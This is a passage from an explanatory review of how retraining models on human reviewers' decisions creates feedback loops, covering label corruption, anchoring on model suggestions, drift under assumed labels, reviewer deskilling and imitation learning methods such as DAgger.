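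Swapping the dialect names in the results alone doesn't fix the problem. About 64% of the paper's posts are in AAE, and the overall accuracy can only be 0.79 if the larger group has the accuracy of 0.87. The figures would be consistent if the names were reversed in both the results and the description of the data, but the paper doesn't show whether they were.

Compared with a random committee, matching raised accuracy on whichever dialect was served worse from 0.66 to 0.72, and shrank the gap between dialects from 21 points to between 16 and 18. This comparison overstates the benefit of matching, because a random committee learns nothing. The same pipeline trained on its own combined answers, without matching, already scored around 0.70 on the worse-served dialect. The first matching method's overall accuracy also had a standard deviation of 0.06 across repetitions, twice its advantage over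 the random committee. The gap shrank further when the scores identified more suitable reviewers.

The case for matching rests mostly on the argument that a closed pipeline needs some outside information about who is reliable. Keswani and colleagues say that a test with real reviewers would be useful, but that public datasets don't currently allow one.

### When reviewers follow the model

The biases in those examples all came from the reviewers, but reviewers can also pass on errors that began with the model. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020) simulated this in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, using records of 31,269 intensive-care stays at a Boston hospital from 1996 to 2019. About 10% of the patients died.

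In their scenario, a model predicts which patients will die. If it wrongly predicts a death and the doctor believes it, the patient gets palliative care instead of treatment, and dies. The prediction then looks correct in the record. A wrong prediction of survival doesn't corrupt the record, because the patient gets treatment, dies anyway, and is correctly labeled as having died.

The simulation simplifies this process. Whenever the model predicts death for a patient who survived, the simulation changes the patient's label to "died" with a fixed probability, called trust. The researchers varied trust from 50% to 100%. The same rule would describe an insurance reviewer who accepts the system's wrong suggestion to refuse a claim, so the results are relevant to fallback labels generally.

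The main measure is the false positive rate, the share of survivors for whom the model predicts death. The researchers set the model's cut-off (the score above which it predicts death) so that this rate started at 20%. Because survivors greatly outnumber deaths, this rate produces many false predictions. Out of 10,000 patients, 9,000 survive, and the model predicts death for 1,800 of them. With 100% trust, the new data contain 2,800 recorded deaths, of which 1,800 are false. With 50% trust, they contain 900 false deaths and 1,000 real ones.

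After every update, the researchers reset the cut-off to bring the false positive rate back to 20%. This doesn't keep the true rate at 20%, because the labels they measure it against are corrupted. In the example, only 7,200 patients still have the label "survived", and the new model may wrongly flag 20% of them, or 1,440. If it also repeats the 1,800 old mistakes, its true false positive rate is 3,240 out of 9,000, or 36%, while the measured rate is still 20%. The actual simulation resets the cut-off on a mixture of old clean data and new data, which slows the rise in the true rate.

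With 100% trust, the false positive rate on untouched test data kept rising as the model was updated. With logistic regression, a simple linear model, AUC hardly changed. AUC is a popular measure of accuracy, defined as the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who died a higher score than a randomly chosen survivor. It depends only on how the model ranks patients, and the ranking stayed about the same while the model predicted death for more and more of them.

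When the labels were clean, a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) performed better with yearly updates than when the researchers trained it only once, on the oldest data. With the feedback loop, the model that was never updated performed better.

Lower trust slowed the growth in false positives. The doctors' own false positive rate, which the researchers varied between 1% and 20%, made little difference. The researchers also tried a more sceptical doctor, whose trust fell as the model's false positive rate rose. This worked for XGBoost but failed for the random forest. The doctor judged the model by its false positive rate on the original training data. The random forest's cut-off rose so much over time that its false positive rate on that data fell, so the doctor trusted it more while it was getting worse on new patients.

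All of these simulated doctors accept errors at random. A real doctor might catch absurd errors but accept plausible ones, which would leave a different set of errors in the labels. The next section covers experiments on how people respond to suggestions.

### Why the remaining errors matter

It also matters which errors get into the labels. In *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022) mostly assumed the worst case, in which every false positive becomes a training label. They used the intensive-care records along with datasets on income and credit risk.

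One comparison was between two ways of cutting the share of survivors with false labels from 20% to 10%. The first raised the cut-off so that the model made half as many false positives. The second left the cut-off alone and corrected a random half of the false positives. Both gave roughly the same number of wrong labels at the first update, but the model deteriorated considerably less with random corrections.

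Adam and colleagues explain this by noting that a higher cut-off removes only the errors near it. In the remaining errors, the model gave a high score to a patient who survived. Random corrections remove some of these too.

This result counts against using confidence thresholds to protect training data. Sending more low-confidence cases to reviewers also removes the errors near the boundary and leaves the confident ones. If the system's decisions then become assumed labels, the comparison suggests that a random audit would protect the next model better than a higher threshold that catches the same number of errors. But the audit would have to check far more cases to catch that many, because most confident decisions are right, and the simulation doesn't account for this extra work.

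More flexible models were more vulnerable to false labels. When false positives started at 20%, a neural network with four hidden layers deteriorated much faster than logistic regression. At a starting rate of 10%, model size had no clear effect. The larger network performs better when labels are clean and data are plentiful, but it also learns false labels more readily. Standard methods to prevent overfitting reduced the damage substantially.

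Keeping the original training data helped in both papers. In the 2022 experiments, more frequent updates did no measurable extra harm as long as the model trained on all the data collected so far. If developers discarded older data, frequent updates made the model significantly worse, because the clean labels from before deployment eventually disappeared. Adam and colleagues found that retraining on recent data, a common recommendation, is one of the worst options once there is a feedback loop.

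### Removing the bad labels afterwards

It is difficult to repair the training data by finding and deleting the corrupted labels. Adam and colleagues tested two methods that estimate whether each training example helps or hurts the model's accuracy on clean data. On the income data, both methods were better than chance at finding labels that the researchers had flipped at random. They did worse at finding labels that the model itself had corrupted, and on the credit data they did no better than chance.

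One plausible reason is that random mistakes stand out from similar cases. The model's mistakes follow a pattern, so many similar cases have the same wrong label and reinforce each other.

The best remedy in both papers was a much cruder one, discarding every new case for which the model had predicted death. This removes every label the model could have corrupted, along with all the correct predictions of death. In the 2020 paper, it came close to an ideal method that removed only the false labels. Randomly deleting the surplus of recorded deaths worked nearly as well. Deleting the predicted deaths with the lowest scores did worse than random deletion, though it gave some protection in the 2022 experiments.

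This remedy works because the researchers know that only one kind of error can corrupt a label. In an insurance system, a reviewer might go along with either a wrong suggestion to pay or a wrong suggestion to refuse. Dropping every label the model might have influenced would then mean dropping every case in which the reviewer saw a suggestion, so the operator would need some labels from reviewers who didn't see the model's suggestions.

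Adam and colleagues suggest, but didn't simulate, a way to measure how much a model influences clinicians. For a randomly chosen fraction of patients, clinicians would record their opinion before seeing the prediction and again immediately afterwards, and the difference would show the model's influence. Developers could leave out the cases where predictions seem unreliable.

### What happens with assumed labels

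Assumed labels put the model's answers into the training data without review. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, study a system that collects *m* new human labels and *k* new model labels in every round, then retrains on all the data so far. They track one statistic, such as the share of healthcare workers in photos who are labeled "nurse", and calculate how far it can drift from the truth.

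The important quantity is how much distortion a single round of training adds. A training method is *consistently calibrated* to within δ if the model's labels change the statistic by at most δ on average, compared with the data it trained on. If so, the total drift is never more than

δ × (*m* + *k*) / *m*

To see why, suppose the training data are off by *B*. New model labels will be off by up to *B* + δ, and new human labels will have no error, so the average error in the new data is at most *k*(*B* + δ)/(*m* + *k*). The drift stops growing when this bound equals *B*, at *B* = *k*δ/*m*. The model then adds another δ, which gives the formula. The limit is 2δ if half the new labels come from the model and 5δ if 80% do, and there is no limit if all of them do.

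The value of δ can be large even for a model that makes sensible decisions. Suppose two thirds of the women in a set of hospital photos are nurses, the rest are doctors, and nothing in the photos distinguishes them. The most accurate strategy is to label all the women as nurses, which is right 67% of the time but raises the share labelled as nurses from 67% to 100%. Labelling a random two thirds of them as nurses keeps the share at 67% but is right only 56% of the time.

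An insurer could train a model on randomly drawn labels without having to decide claims by lottery. It could act on the model's most likely answer and store for training an answer drawn at random according to the model's probabilities. If those probabilities were accurate, the stored labels would keep the overall proportions about right.

In experiments, the amount of drift depended heavily on the task. On a set of images in which half were dogs, an ordinary image classifier behaved much like the lottery. When 80% of new labels came from the model, the share of images it labelled as dogs had grown by only 0.8 percentage points after 90 rounds, and its overall accuracy had risen by 1.6 points. When half the new labels came from the model, the increases were 0.3 and 2.4 points. Accuracy rose because the classifier had ten times as much data. Assumed labels can therefore do more good than harm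 when the model is good and its errors are balanced.

The second task was to label the people in pictures of activities such as cooking. For activities where about 70% of the people in the original labels were women, the first model already labeled the person a woman 90% of the time. After 16 rounds, this had risen to 97% when the model supplied 80% of the labels, and to 95% when it supplied half. For activities that mostly showed men, the labels drifted toward men. The initial δ was so large that the formula doesn't rule out the share reaching 100%.

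Language models showed the same contrast between sampling and picking the most likely answer. Taori and Hashimoto retrained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, for 13 rounds, with 80% of the new text coming from the model. They counted quotation marks as a rough measure of repetitive text. When the model sampled its words at random from the likely options, the average number per output rose from 0.4 to 0.6. When it searched for the most probable text, the average rose from 2.5 to 5.7, which was more than the predicted limit. That limit wasn't guaranteed to hold, because the researchers had estimated δ from the first model alone.

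For the insurer in the earlier example, which has 2,000 fallback labels and 8,000 assumed labels a day, the formula limits drift to 5δ if the cases people label are chosen at random. In a deferral system, people instead label the cases where the model has low confidence, and the model labels the rest.

All 500 automated battery claims get assumed labels, and 40% of those labels are wrong. For these claims *m* is zero, so the human labels on other claims do nothing to correct the model. If the insurer audited a random 5% of its automated decisions, it would get about 25 human labels a day for battery claims. The same calculation, applied to these claims alone, would then give a limit of 20δ, which is a weak guarantee, but without the audit there is none.

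Labels assumed correct because nobody complained are also biased toward payment. A customer whose honest claim was refused may well object, but a fraudster who got paid will not. An insurer that corrects labels only after complaints will therefore fix some of the wrong refusals and almost none of the wrong payments. A model trained on these labels would learn to pay out too often.

### When a prediction prevents the outcome

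Labels can mislead the next model even when all of them are accurate. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2021) examines risk scores that people act on. Suppose a score identifies patients at high risk of a heart attack, doctors treat them, and the treatment prevents most of the heart attacks. A model retrained on these patients will predict a fairly low risk for people like them. If the hospital replaces the old score with the new one, doctors may stop treating such patients.

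Here, acting on a correct prediction makes it look wrong, whereas in the intensive-care scenario, acting on a wrong prediction made it come true. The problem here depends on the assumptions that the treatment works and that the new model doesn't account for it. More careful labelling wouldn't help, because the labels correctly record that the patients did not have heart attacks. The developers would need to know who got treatment because of the score.

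The problem affects labels based on what happened later, such as deaths or loan defaults, but not fallback labels that record a reviewer's judgement of the evidence.

### Correcting reviewers when the truth is known

An inaccurate reviewer can still be very useful if someone knows how they tend to be wrong. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a weather model that tracks day-to-day changes but always forecasts too high. A system that uses the forecasts unchanged might decide they aren't worth paying for, even though they could be well worth the price if it first subtracted the usual error.

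For each case, the system either uses its own prediction or pays an expert for an answer. Before receiving the answer, it chooses a rule that corrects the answer based on how far it is from the system's prediction. Once the true outcome is known, the system uses it to improve the rule.

Because the early corrections are poor, a useful expert may not seem worth the fee. If the system stops consulting the expert, it never learns the right correction, which is similar to the lock-in described in the previous section. The algorithm calculates how much of the early error could be due to corrections it has not finished learning, and keeps consulting the expert as long as the expert might still be worth the fee.

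In tests on one artificial dataset and three based on weather records, the method's total cost (prediction error plus fees) was about 2% to 7% lower than that of the best competing method. The competing methods all used the expert's answer unchanged. On two of the weather datasets, the method paid for an answer in every scored round, so its advantage there can't have come from choosing when to ask. The experts were forecasting models and simulated sensors. Human reviewers' errors may be harder to correct because they can change with tiredness, new instructions or what is on the screen.

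The method also assumes that the true outcome arrives after every case, and that asking the expert doesn't affect it. The weather satisfies both conditions, but a closed deferral pipeline fails the first. If a reviewer's decision is the only record of the correct answer, the reviewer's measured error is always zero, so the method has nothing to learn a correction from. An insurer might eventually find out the truth about a few claims, perhaps from a court case, and could use them to estimate its reviewers' typical errors. But claims that end up in court are unlikely to be typical, so a correction based on them could be badly wrong for ordinary claims.

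## How people's decisions change when they review for a machine

The researchers chose how often the simulated doctors in the previous section accepted wrong predictions. Experiments with real people can measure that rate. They also show effects the simulations left out, including changes in how people judge a case before they see any suggestion about it.

### Labelling with suggestions on the screen

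*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured anchoring among 410 paid crowdworkers. The main task was to label 200 quotes from community discussions in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination. Workers picked from 20 labels, such as "Not wanting to get the virus", and could apply as many as they thought fitted. Five workers labelled each quote, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it.

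One group worked unaided, and three others saw labels suggested by the language model GPT-4. Of these three, the first saw a list headed "Suggested tags", the second saw the same list with a note that the tags came from AI, and the third saw the suggested labels already highlighted on the form. The researchers also repeated parts of the experiment with another language model, Llama 3.1, and with quotes from discussions in Boston.

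The suggestions didn't save any time. Unaided workers took 54 seconds per quote on average, and workers with GPT-4's suggestions took between 66 and 79. Workers with suggestions may have spent some of the extra time rating them. They felt more confident in their answers than unaided workers and reported understanding the task better, but the groups didn't differ significantly on questions that tested basic understanding.

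Workers' labels changed a lot when they could see GPT-4's suggestions. In the unaided group, the majority chose 40% of the labels GPT-4 had proposed for the same quotes. In the groups that saw the proposals, the figure was between 81% and 87%, whether or not the screen mentioned AI. Assuming the first 40% would have been chosen anyway, seeing the suggestions led workers to adopt roughly 70% to 80% of the rest.

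Workers also agreed with each other more when they saw suggestions. All five chose a proposed label 38% of the time when the form had already highlighted it, compared with 8% without suggestions. Agreement between reviewers usually counts as evidence that their labels are reliable, but here it rose because all five had seen the same list. This is a problem for pipelines that rely on majority votes, which only cancel out errors that reviewers make independently.

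### Why a model scores better on labels it suggested

Schroeder and colleagues then graded GPT-4 against the workers' labels using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the model's labels that are correct with the share of the correct labels that the model found. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the majority labels of unaided workers and 0.79 against those of workers who had seen its suggestions as a list. Llama 3.1's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same comparison.

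Neither model had improved. The quotes and the models' labels were the same in both tests, and only the answer key had changed. Suppose unaided reviewers would disagree with a model on 40 claims out of 100. If seeing the model's answers leads them to agree on 20 of those, its measured accuracy rises from 60% to 80%, even though the model is the same.

A failed retraining could also go unnoticed if reviewers saw the old model's suggestions. An insurer that trains a new model on its reviewers' decisions would normally keep some of those decisions back as a test set, and the new model would score higher on that test for reproducing the old model's suggestions. Testing the new model against a second model's labels isn't a safe alternative either. Llama 3.1 scored 0.62 against GPT-4's labels, well above its score against labels from unaided people.

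The suggestions clearly changed the conclusions someone would draw from the data. Unaided workers found four quotes in which a speaker based vaccine decisions on data, while workers with a list of suggestions found 19. None of this proves that the suggestions made the labels worse, because the task is subjective and the suggestions may have reminded people of labels they had overlooked.

The effect may be smaller among professional reviewers. Schroeder and colleagues deliberately chose an ambiguous task, and they warn that crowdworkers may be easier to influence than people who know the subject. Someone who has handled insurance claims for ten years, for example, may well be harder to sway.

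### Where repeated retraining leads

If the answers people give with a model's help are used to train the next model, which then helps people, the quality of the answers could rise or fall over time. *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration* (Sühr, Samadi and Farronato, 2024) describes this process with a curve called the collaborative characteristic function. The horizontal axis is the quality of the model's advice, measured against the truth. The vertical axis is the average quality of the answers people give with that advice. The two are equal on the diagonal, so people's answers are better than the advice where the curve is above the diagonal and worse where it is below.

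The height of the curve at the first model's quality gives the quality of the people's answers. The theory assumes that the next model imitates those answers perfectly, so it has the same quality, and the next round starts from there. Quality rises from round to round while the curve is above the diagonal and falls while it is below. It stops changing at a *stable point*, where the curve meets the diagonal and people's answers are on average exactly as good as the model's advice.

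In an invented example, an insurer's reviewers see a suggestion to pay or refuse on every claim, and they overturn 30% of the wrong suggestions and 10% of the right ones. If the model is right 60% of the time, then out of 100 claims the reviewers fix 12 mistakes and introduce 6, so their decisions are 66% accurate. The next model, trained on those decisions, starts at 66%, and the reviewers bring that up to 69.6%. Over further rounds, accuracy levels off at 75%, where the reviewers introduce as many mistakes as they fix (7.5 per 100 claims).

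If the insurer begins with a model that is right 90% of the time, the same reviewers fix 3 mistakes and introduce 9 in every 100 cases, which lowers accuracy to 84%. The next round lowers it to 80.4%, and it eventually settles at 75% here too. Retraining has made the model less accurate, even though the reviewers were three times as likely to overturn a wrong suggestion as a right one.

If reviewers overturn a share *c* of wrong suggestions and a share *s* of right ones, quality settles at *c* / (*c* + *s*). Anchoring that halves both shares slows the process but doesn't change where it ends. Anchoring that mostly stops people from catching errors lowers that level. For example, if reviewers overturned 10% of wrong suggestions and 5% of right ones, quality would settle at about 67%. If they accepted everything, a model that started at 60% would stay at 60%.

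Real curves may bend because people may react differently to good and bad advice, and a bent curve can have several stable points. For example, a curve might cross the diagonal at 60%, 75% and 90%, lying below it between the first two points and above it between the last two. A company that starts with a model at 80% would then end up at 90%, while a company that starts at 70% with the same staff and procedures would sink to 60%.

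Neither company could tell which of these was happening. Without knowing the correct answers, a company can measure only how well each model matches its own staff's decisions, and under the theory's assumptions every new model matches them perfectly. Sühr and colleagues give the example of a healthcare company that trains on doctors' diagnoses and can't tell whether diagnoses are steadily improving or getting worse unless it pays to find out what patients really had.

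### The knapsack experiment

Drawing the curve requires a task with known correct answers. Sühr and colleagues used the knapsack problem, in which people choose from 18 items, each with a weight and a value, and try to pack as much value as possible without exceeding a weight limit. The problem is hard for people, but a computer can find the best solution. Answer quality is the value packed as a share of the maximum possible.

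The researchers recruited 1,408 people in the UK and analysed the answers of 1,289, after removing those who had reloaded the page or used the back button. Each participant had up to three minutes for each of ten problems. Some received advice from one of six models, whose average quality ranged from 72% to 92%, and others worked alone.

| | Quality of the advice | Quality of people's answers |
|---|---|---|
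| No advice | – | 90.9% |
| Worst model | 72% | 89.4% |
| Best model | 92% | 92.6% |

People who got the worst model's advice did much better than that advice. They did slightly worse than people with no advice, though that difference could be chance. People who got the best model's advice improved on it by only about half a percentage point on average, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Sühr and colleagues therefore place a stable point at about 92% and conclude that a company could start with any model in the tested range and still end up near that point.

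The advice improved by 20 percentage points from the worst model to the best, but people's answers improved by only about three. Most of the gain from retraining would therefore come in the first round. A company that deployed the worst model would collect answers of 89.4% quality, and a perfect imitator trained on them would close most of the gap between that model and the stable point.

This result is encouraging, but the task made it more likely. Participants could see the total value of their own solution and of the model's, so they could easily check the advice, whereas a claims reviewer has no such score for whether a claim is honest. Even with both values visible, participants sometimes submitted a solution worth less than the model's. As the models improved, people followed the advice more often, but when they ignored it, their answers were increasingly likely to be worse than the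 advice. If everyone had submitted the more valuable solution, the stable point would have been higher.

The location of the stable point is also uncertain. The experiment detected no improvement at 92%, but there may have been one, and no better models were tested. On a stricter measure, the share of solutions that were exactly optimal, people improved on even the best model, so the tested range contained no stable point on that measure.

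Sühr and colleagues approximated the curve by joining the results from six models, all trained on optimal solutions. They never ran the loop itself, which would have meant training a model on one group's answers, giving its advice to a new group, and repeating this several times. They acknowledge that models trained on people's answers would probably produce a different curve, for instance because people might find these models' mistakes harder to spot.

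Participants also saw every problem, whereas in a deferral system the curve could describe only the deferred cases.

### Paying people to do better

Paying people for accuracy might reduce careless reviewing. Sühr and colleagues tested such payments on four groups of about 100 people, who worked without advice. Everyone who averaged at least 70% of the best possible value earned £2. One group got nothing more, and the others got an extra 2p, 10p or 20p for each percentage point above 70%. Someone who averaged 90% would earn £2 with no bonus and £6 with the largest one.

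The bonuses had no detectable effect. The group without a bonus averaged 89.7%, and the groups with one averaged between 88.6% (for the largest bonus) and 90%. Confusion about the payment rules is an unlikely explanation, because adding a quiz on them made no significant difference.

The researchers note that participants already earned more than the minimum wage on average, and that a different kind of bonus might work. People may also have been close to the best they could do in three minutes. Nobody in the bonus comparison had help from a model, so the result doesn't show whether money would make people check advice more carefully.

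A more basic problem in a closed deferral pipeline is that the operator can only pay reviewers for agreeing with the model or with each other. Reviewers who anchor on the model's output already agree too much, and these payments would reward them for it.

### What a filtered queue does to standards

A system can also influence reviewers without showing them suggestions, by selecting the cases they see. *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) found that people widen a category when examples of it become rare. As blue dots became rarer, participants began to call purple dots blue. As threatening faces became rarer, they began to see neutral faces as threatening. Their judgments of whether requests were ethical shifted in a similar way. The effect persisted even when the researchers warned people about it, and when they told and paid them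 to resist it.

Suppose a forum's automated system learns to remove obvious abuse. The moderators then see less of it, and they may start to treat merely rude posts as abusive. The next version trains on those decisions, removes rude posts automatically, and leaves the moderators with an even milder queue. After several rounds, the forum could have a much stricter policy without anyone having decided to adopt one.

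But applying the finding to review queues is an inference. Levari and colleagues' participants judged dots, faces and requests, and no system filtered the cases by confidence or learned from the answers.

Deferral can also make the important cases more common among those that people review. In the earlier example with storm and theft claims, 5.8% of all claims were fraudulent, but 22% of the reviewed ones were. An experiment in which the important cases become rarer isn't direct evidence of how reviewers behave when fraud is unusually common in their queue.

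Most studies of visual search find the opposite effect, according to Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021). People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, because they become more reluctant to call an ambiguous item a target. An airport screener who almost never sees a weapon would then be more likely to let one through. Lyu and colleagues found that feedback on people's answers affects how rarity changes their judgements. Reviewers in a closed pipeline don't find out whether they were right, so one of the first things to check before applying a laboratory result to them is whether its participants received feedback.

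A shift in reviewers' standards in either direction affects the labels. Two identical posts could get different fallback labels because one arrived in a week when the queue was full of abuse and the other in a quiet week.

### Bias that passes from people to a model and back

Seeing a machine's answers to earlier cases can also change how people judge the next one. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) traced how a small bias passed from one group of people to a model and then to a second group.

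In the first stage, 50 people looked at sets of 12 faces for half a second each and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were sad, but people answered "sad" 53% of the time. The researchers then trained an image classifier on these 5,000 judgements. It classified 65% of new sets as sad.

To find out why the bias grew, they trained the same kind of classifier on labels of differing quality.

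| Training labels | Accuracy of the labels | Bias towards "sad" in the labels | Bias of the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answers | 100% | 0 points | 1 point |
| True answers, 3% switched | 97% | 3 points | 3 points |
| People's judgements | 63% | 3 points | 15 points |
| Random answers | 50% | 3 points | 50 points |

The same three-point bias did little harm when the labels were accurate, but it completely determined the model's answers when the labels were random. As with the nurses in the hospital photos, a model that can't tell the cases apart does best by always giving the most common answer. Fallback labels come from the hard cases, where reviewers probably contradict each other most, so a slight tendency that reviewers share, such as giving claimants the benefit of the doubt, could become a strong one in the model.

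In the last stage, new participants judged 300 sets of faces. They answered first, then saw the model's answer and could change their own. When the model disagreed with them, they switched 33% of the time. This is lower than the acceptance rates of 50% to 100% in the simulated hospital, but committing to an answer before seeing the model's may have made these participants harder to sway. The crowdworkers who labelled quotes saw the suggestions before answering and adopted far more of them, although the tasks are too different for a direct comparison.

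More worryingly, people picked up the model's bias and applied it to new cases by themselves. The bias appeared in their first answers, which they gave before seeing what the model said about that set. In a baseline test, these participants had no bias, answering "sad" 49.9% of the time. That figure was 50.7% in the first block of trials with the model and 61.4% in the last.

Hiding the model's suggestion, the usual defence against anchoring, may not be enough, because a reviewer may have already learned from earlier claims what the model tends to suggest. An operator who wants independent labels may need reviewers who haven't worked with the model, or at least not recently.

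Glickman and Sharot also ran the experiment with people in place of the model. A second group studied the first group's answers and then judged new sets, and a third group saw the second group's answers. The bias did not grow at either step. When the researchers told participants that the model's answers came from another person, the participants still became more biased, but less so. Both the model's behaviour and people's beliefs about AI seem to contribute to the effect. The effect also depends on an initial bias. People who worked with an accurate model became more accurate.

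The face experiment covers one pass around the loop, from people to a model to other people. Glickman and Sharot did not train a second model on the biased answers, and Sühr and colleagues did not train one on their participants' solutions. A model trained on answers that are 61% "sad" would probably be more biased than the first one, but neither experiment shows how much the bias would grow or whether people would eventually notice. The faces were also shown for only half a second, which makes judgements unusually uncertain. A reviewer with a full case file and several minutes might be harder to sway.

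### Whether reviewers lose skill

People who work with a machine might also get worse at the task when the machine is off. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced such a system in late 2021. From then on, the system switched on or off automatically depending on the date.

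The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the roughly three months before AI was introduced with 648 from the roughly three months after, all performed without AI. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the introduction and 22.4% after it. The drop was 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and it remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

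Because this was an observational study, other changes at the time may have affected the results. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed up capacity at the clinics. They took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 before AI was introduced to 1,382 afterwards, including those done with AI. The doctors may have been busier, and the new patients may have been healthier in ways that age and sex don't capture. Data on how long the doctors spent looking might have helped to separate these explanations, but the researchers had none.

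Doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, more than they found without it in the same months but no more than before the system arrived. If the AI helps at all, loss of skill alone could explain this only if it were large enough to cancel out that help. A shift toward patients with fewer adenomas would lower detection rates both with and without AI, even if doctors had lost no skill. The drop was largest at the two clinics that had started with the highest detection rates, which Budzyń and colleagues concede could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high figures to be followed by more ordinary ones.

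Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), cautioned against concluding that AI alone caused the drop. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, accepted the finding but argued that doctors practise a task less once a tool reliably does it and turn their attention elsewhere, for example to examining the whole bowel surface. On this view, the shift is harmful only if nobody preserves the skills needed when the tool is absent or wrong. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori described their study as hypothesis-generating.

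If the effect is real, it also distorts the usual test of whether AI helps, which compares results with and without it. After the AI was introduced, detection was 22.4% in examinations without it and 25.3% in examinations with it. But the doctors had been working with the system for weeks by then, so 22.4% may understate what they could do before. An insurer that measures its model's value by switching it off for a day has the same problem.

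There is little other evidence. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. A newer trial did not reproduce the result. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used AI, while they used it, and after they stopped. It measured the share of colonoscopies in which doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres.

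| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had AI. Neither group's results differed significantly between the first phase and the last, so the trial found no lasting harm or learning. It could have missed a modest change, especially because some of the less experienced doctors performed fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase.

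The two studies don't necessarily conflict. The Polish doctors were switching between days with AI and days without it, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once the AI is gone. That would help little in a deferral system, because its reviewers keep working alongside the model while their decisions go into the training data.

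## What happens when machines are retrained on human interventions

The best evidence that retraining on people's decisions can improve a system comes from robotics. When a robot is about to fail, a person can take control and finish the difficult part. This is called an *intervention*. Like a fallback decision, it gets the task done and leaves a record that developers can train on. In the robotics experiments, people usually watched the whole task, and it was usually clear at the end whether the task had succeeded, but neither is true of most deferral systems.

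### Why demonstrations are not enough

The simplest way to teach a robot from people is to record an expert doing the task and train a *policy* (the rule that picks an action from what the robot observes) to copy the expert's actions. The recordings cover only situations the expert got into. For example, a driver who stays in the middle of the road never demonstrates how to get back from the edge. If the policy makes a small steering error and the car ends up at the edge, the policy has no examples of how to recover, so it's likely to make another error and drift further.

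*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows how large this effect can be. Let *T* be the number of steps in the task and ε the probability that the policy departs from the expert's choice in a situation the expert would reach. The chance of making at least one mistake is at most *T*ε, and one mistake can spoil up to *T* steps. If each spoiled step adds a loss of 1, the policy's loss can exceed the expert's by as much as *T*²ε, and on some tasks it does grow with the square of the task's length. With an error rate of one in 1,000, the maximum extra loss is 10 for a task of 100 steps and 40 for a task of 200.

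Their remedy, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), collects labels in the situations that the policy gets itself into:

1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Run the policy and record every situation it reaches.
3. Have the expert say what they would have done in each one.
4. Add these labels to all the earlier data, retrain, and go back to step 2.

After enough rounds, the best policy found has an extra cost of at most about *uT*ε, plus a constant. *T* is the number of steps in the task, ε is the error rate on the situations the policies reached, and *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately. If *u* is 5 and ε is 0.001, the first term is 0.5 for 100 steps and 1 for 200, so it grows only in proportion to the length of the task.

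This guarantee depends on the expert being able to recover from the policy's mistakes with little added loss. If one slip ruins the rest of the task, as when a robot drops a glass, *u* can be as large as *T* and the bound is quadratic again. The policy must also be flexible enough to copy the expert across all the collected situations, which are more varied than the demonstrations, so ε may be higher than before. The number of retraining rounds has to grow roughly in proportion to *uT*. The expert is the standard throughout, so the bound does not guarantee a policy that beats the expert.

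Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game in which the kart can fall off the track. A person supplied the correct steering, and each round added one lap of about 1,000 examples. Training on more of the person's own laps didn't help, because the laps were nearly all alike. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell off after five rounds and never did after 15. In a second game, Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before reaching an obstacle. A policy trained only on its demonstrations would walk up to an obstacle and get stuck there. DAgger collected labels for that position, and the policy learned to get unstuck.

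The expert in DAgger labels every situation the policy reaches, including those where the policy was confident, so the feedback is not selective. An insurer would have to pay reviewers to check every automated claim to get the same kind of data.

### Who decides when a person takes over

Labelling every moment is awkward when the machine is moving, because the person has to say how they would have steered without being allowed to steer. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) calls this unnatural for tasks like driving. In a variant called HG-DAgger, the person instead watches the robot and takes control when it starts to go wrong, and only the stretches under human control produce expert labels.

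*UniIntervene++* (2026) describes another variant, ThriftyDAgger, which hands over control based on how novel and how risky the situation is. This is close to a deferral system and has the same weakness, because a robot that doesn't recognise a dangerous situation won't ask for help. Checking for novelty should make such failures less common.

With HG-DAgger, the mistakes a person can see don't depend on the machine's confidence. However, someone has to watch all the time, including the long stretches when nothing goes wrong.

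### Robots that learn on the job

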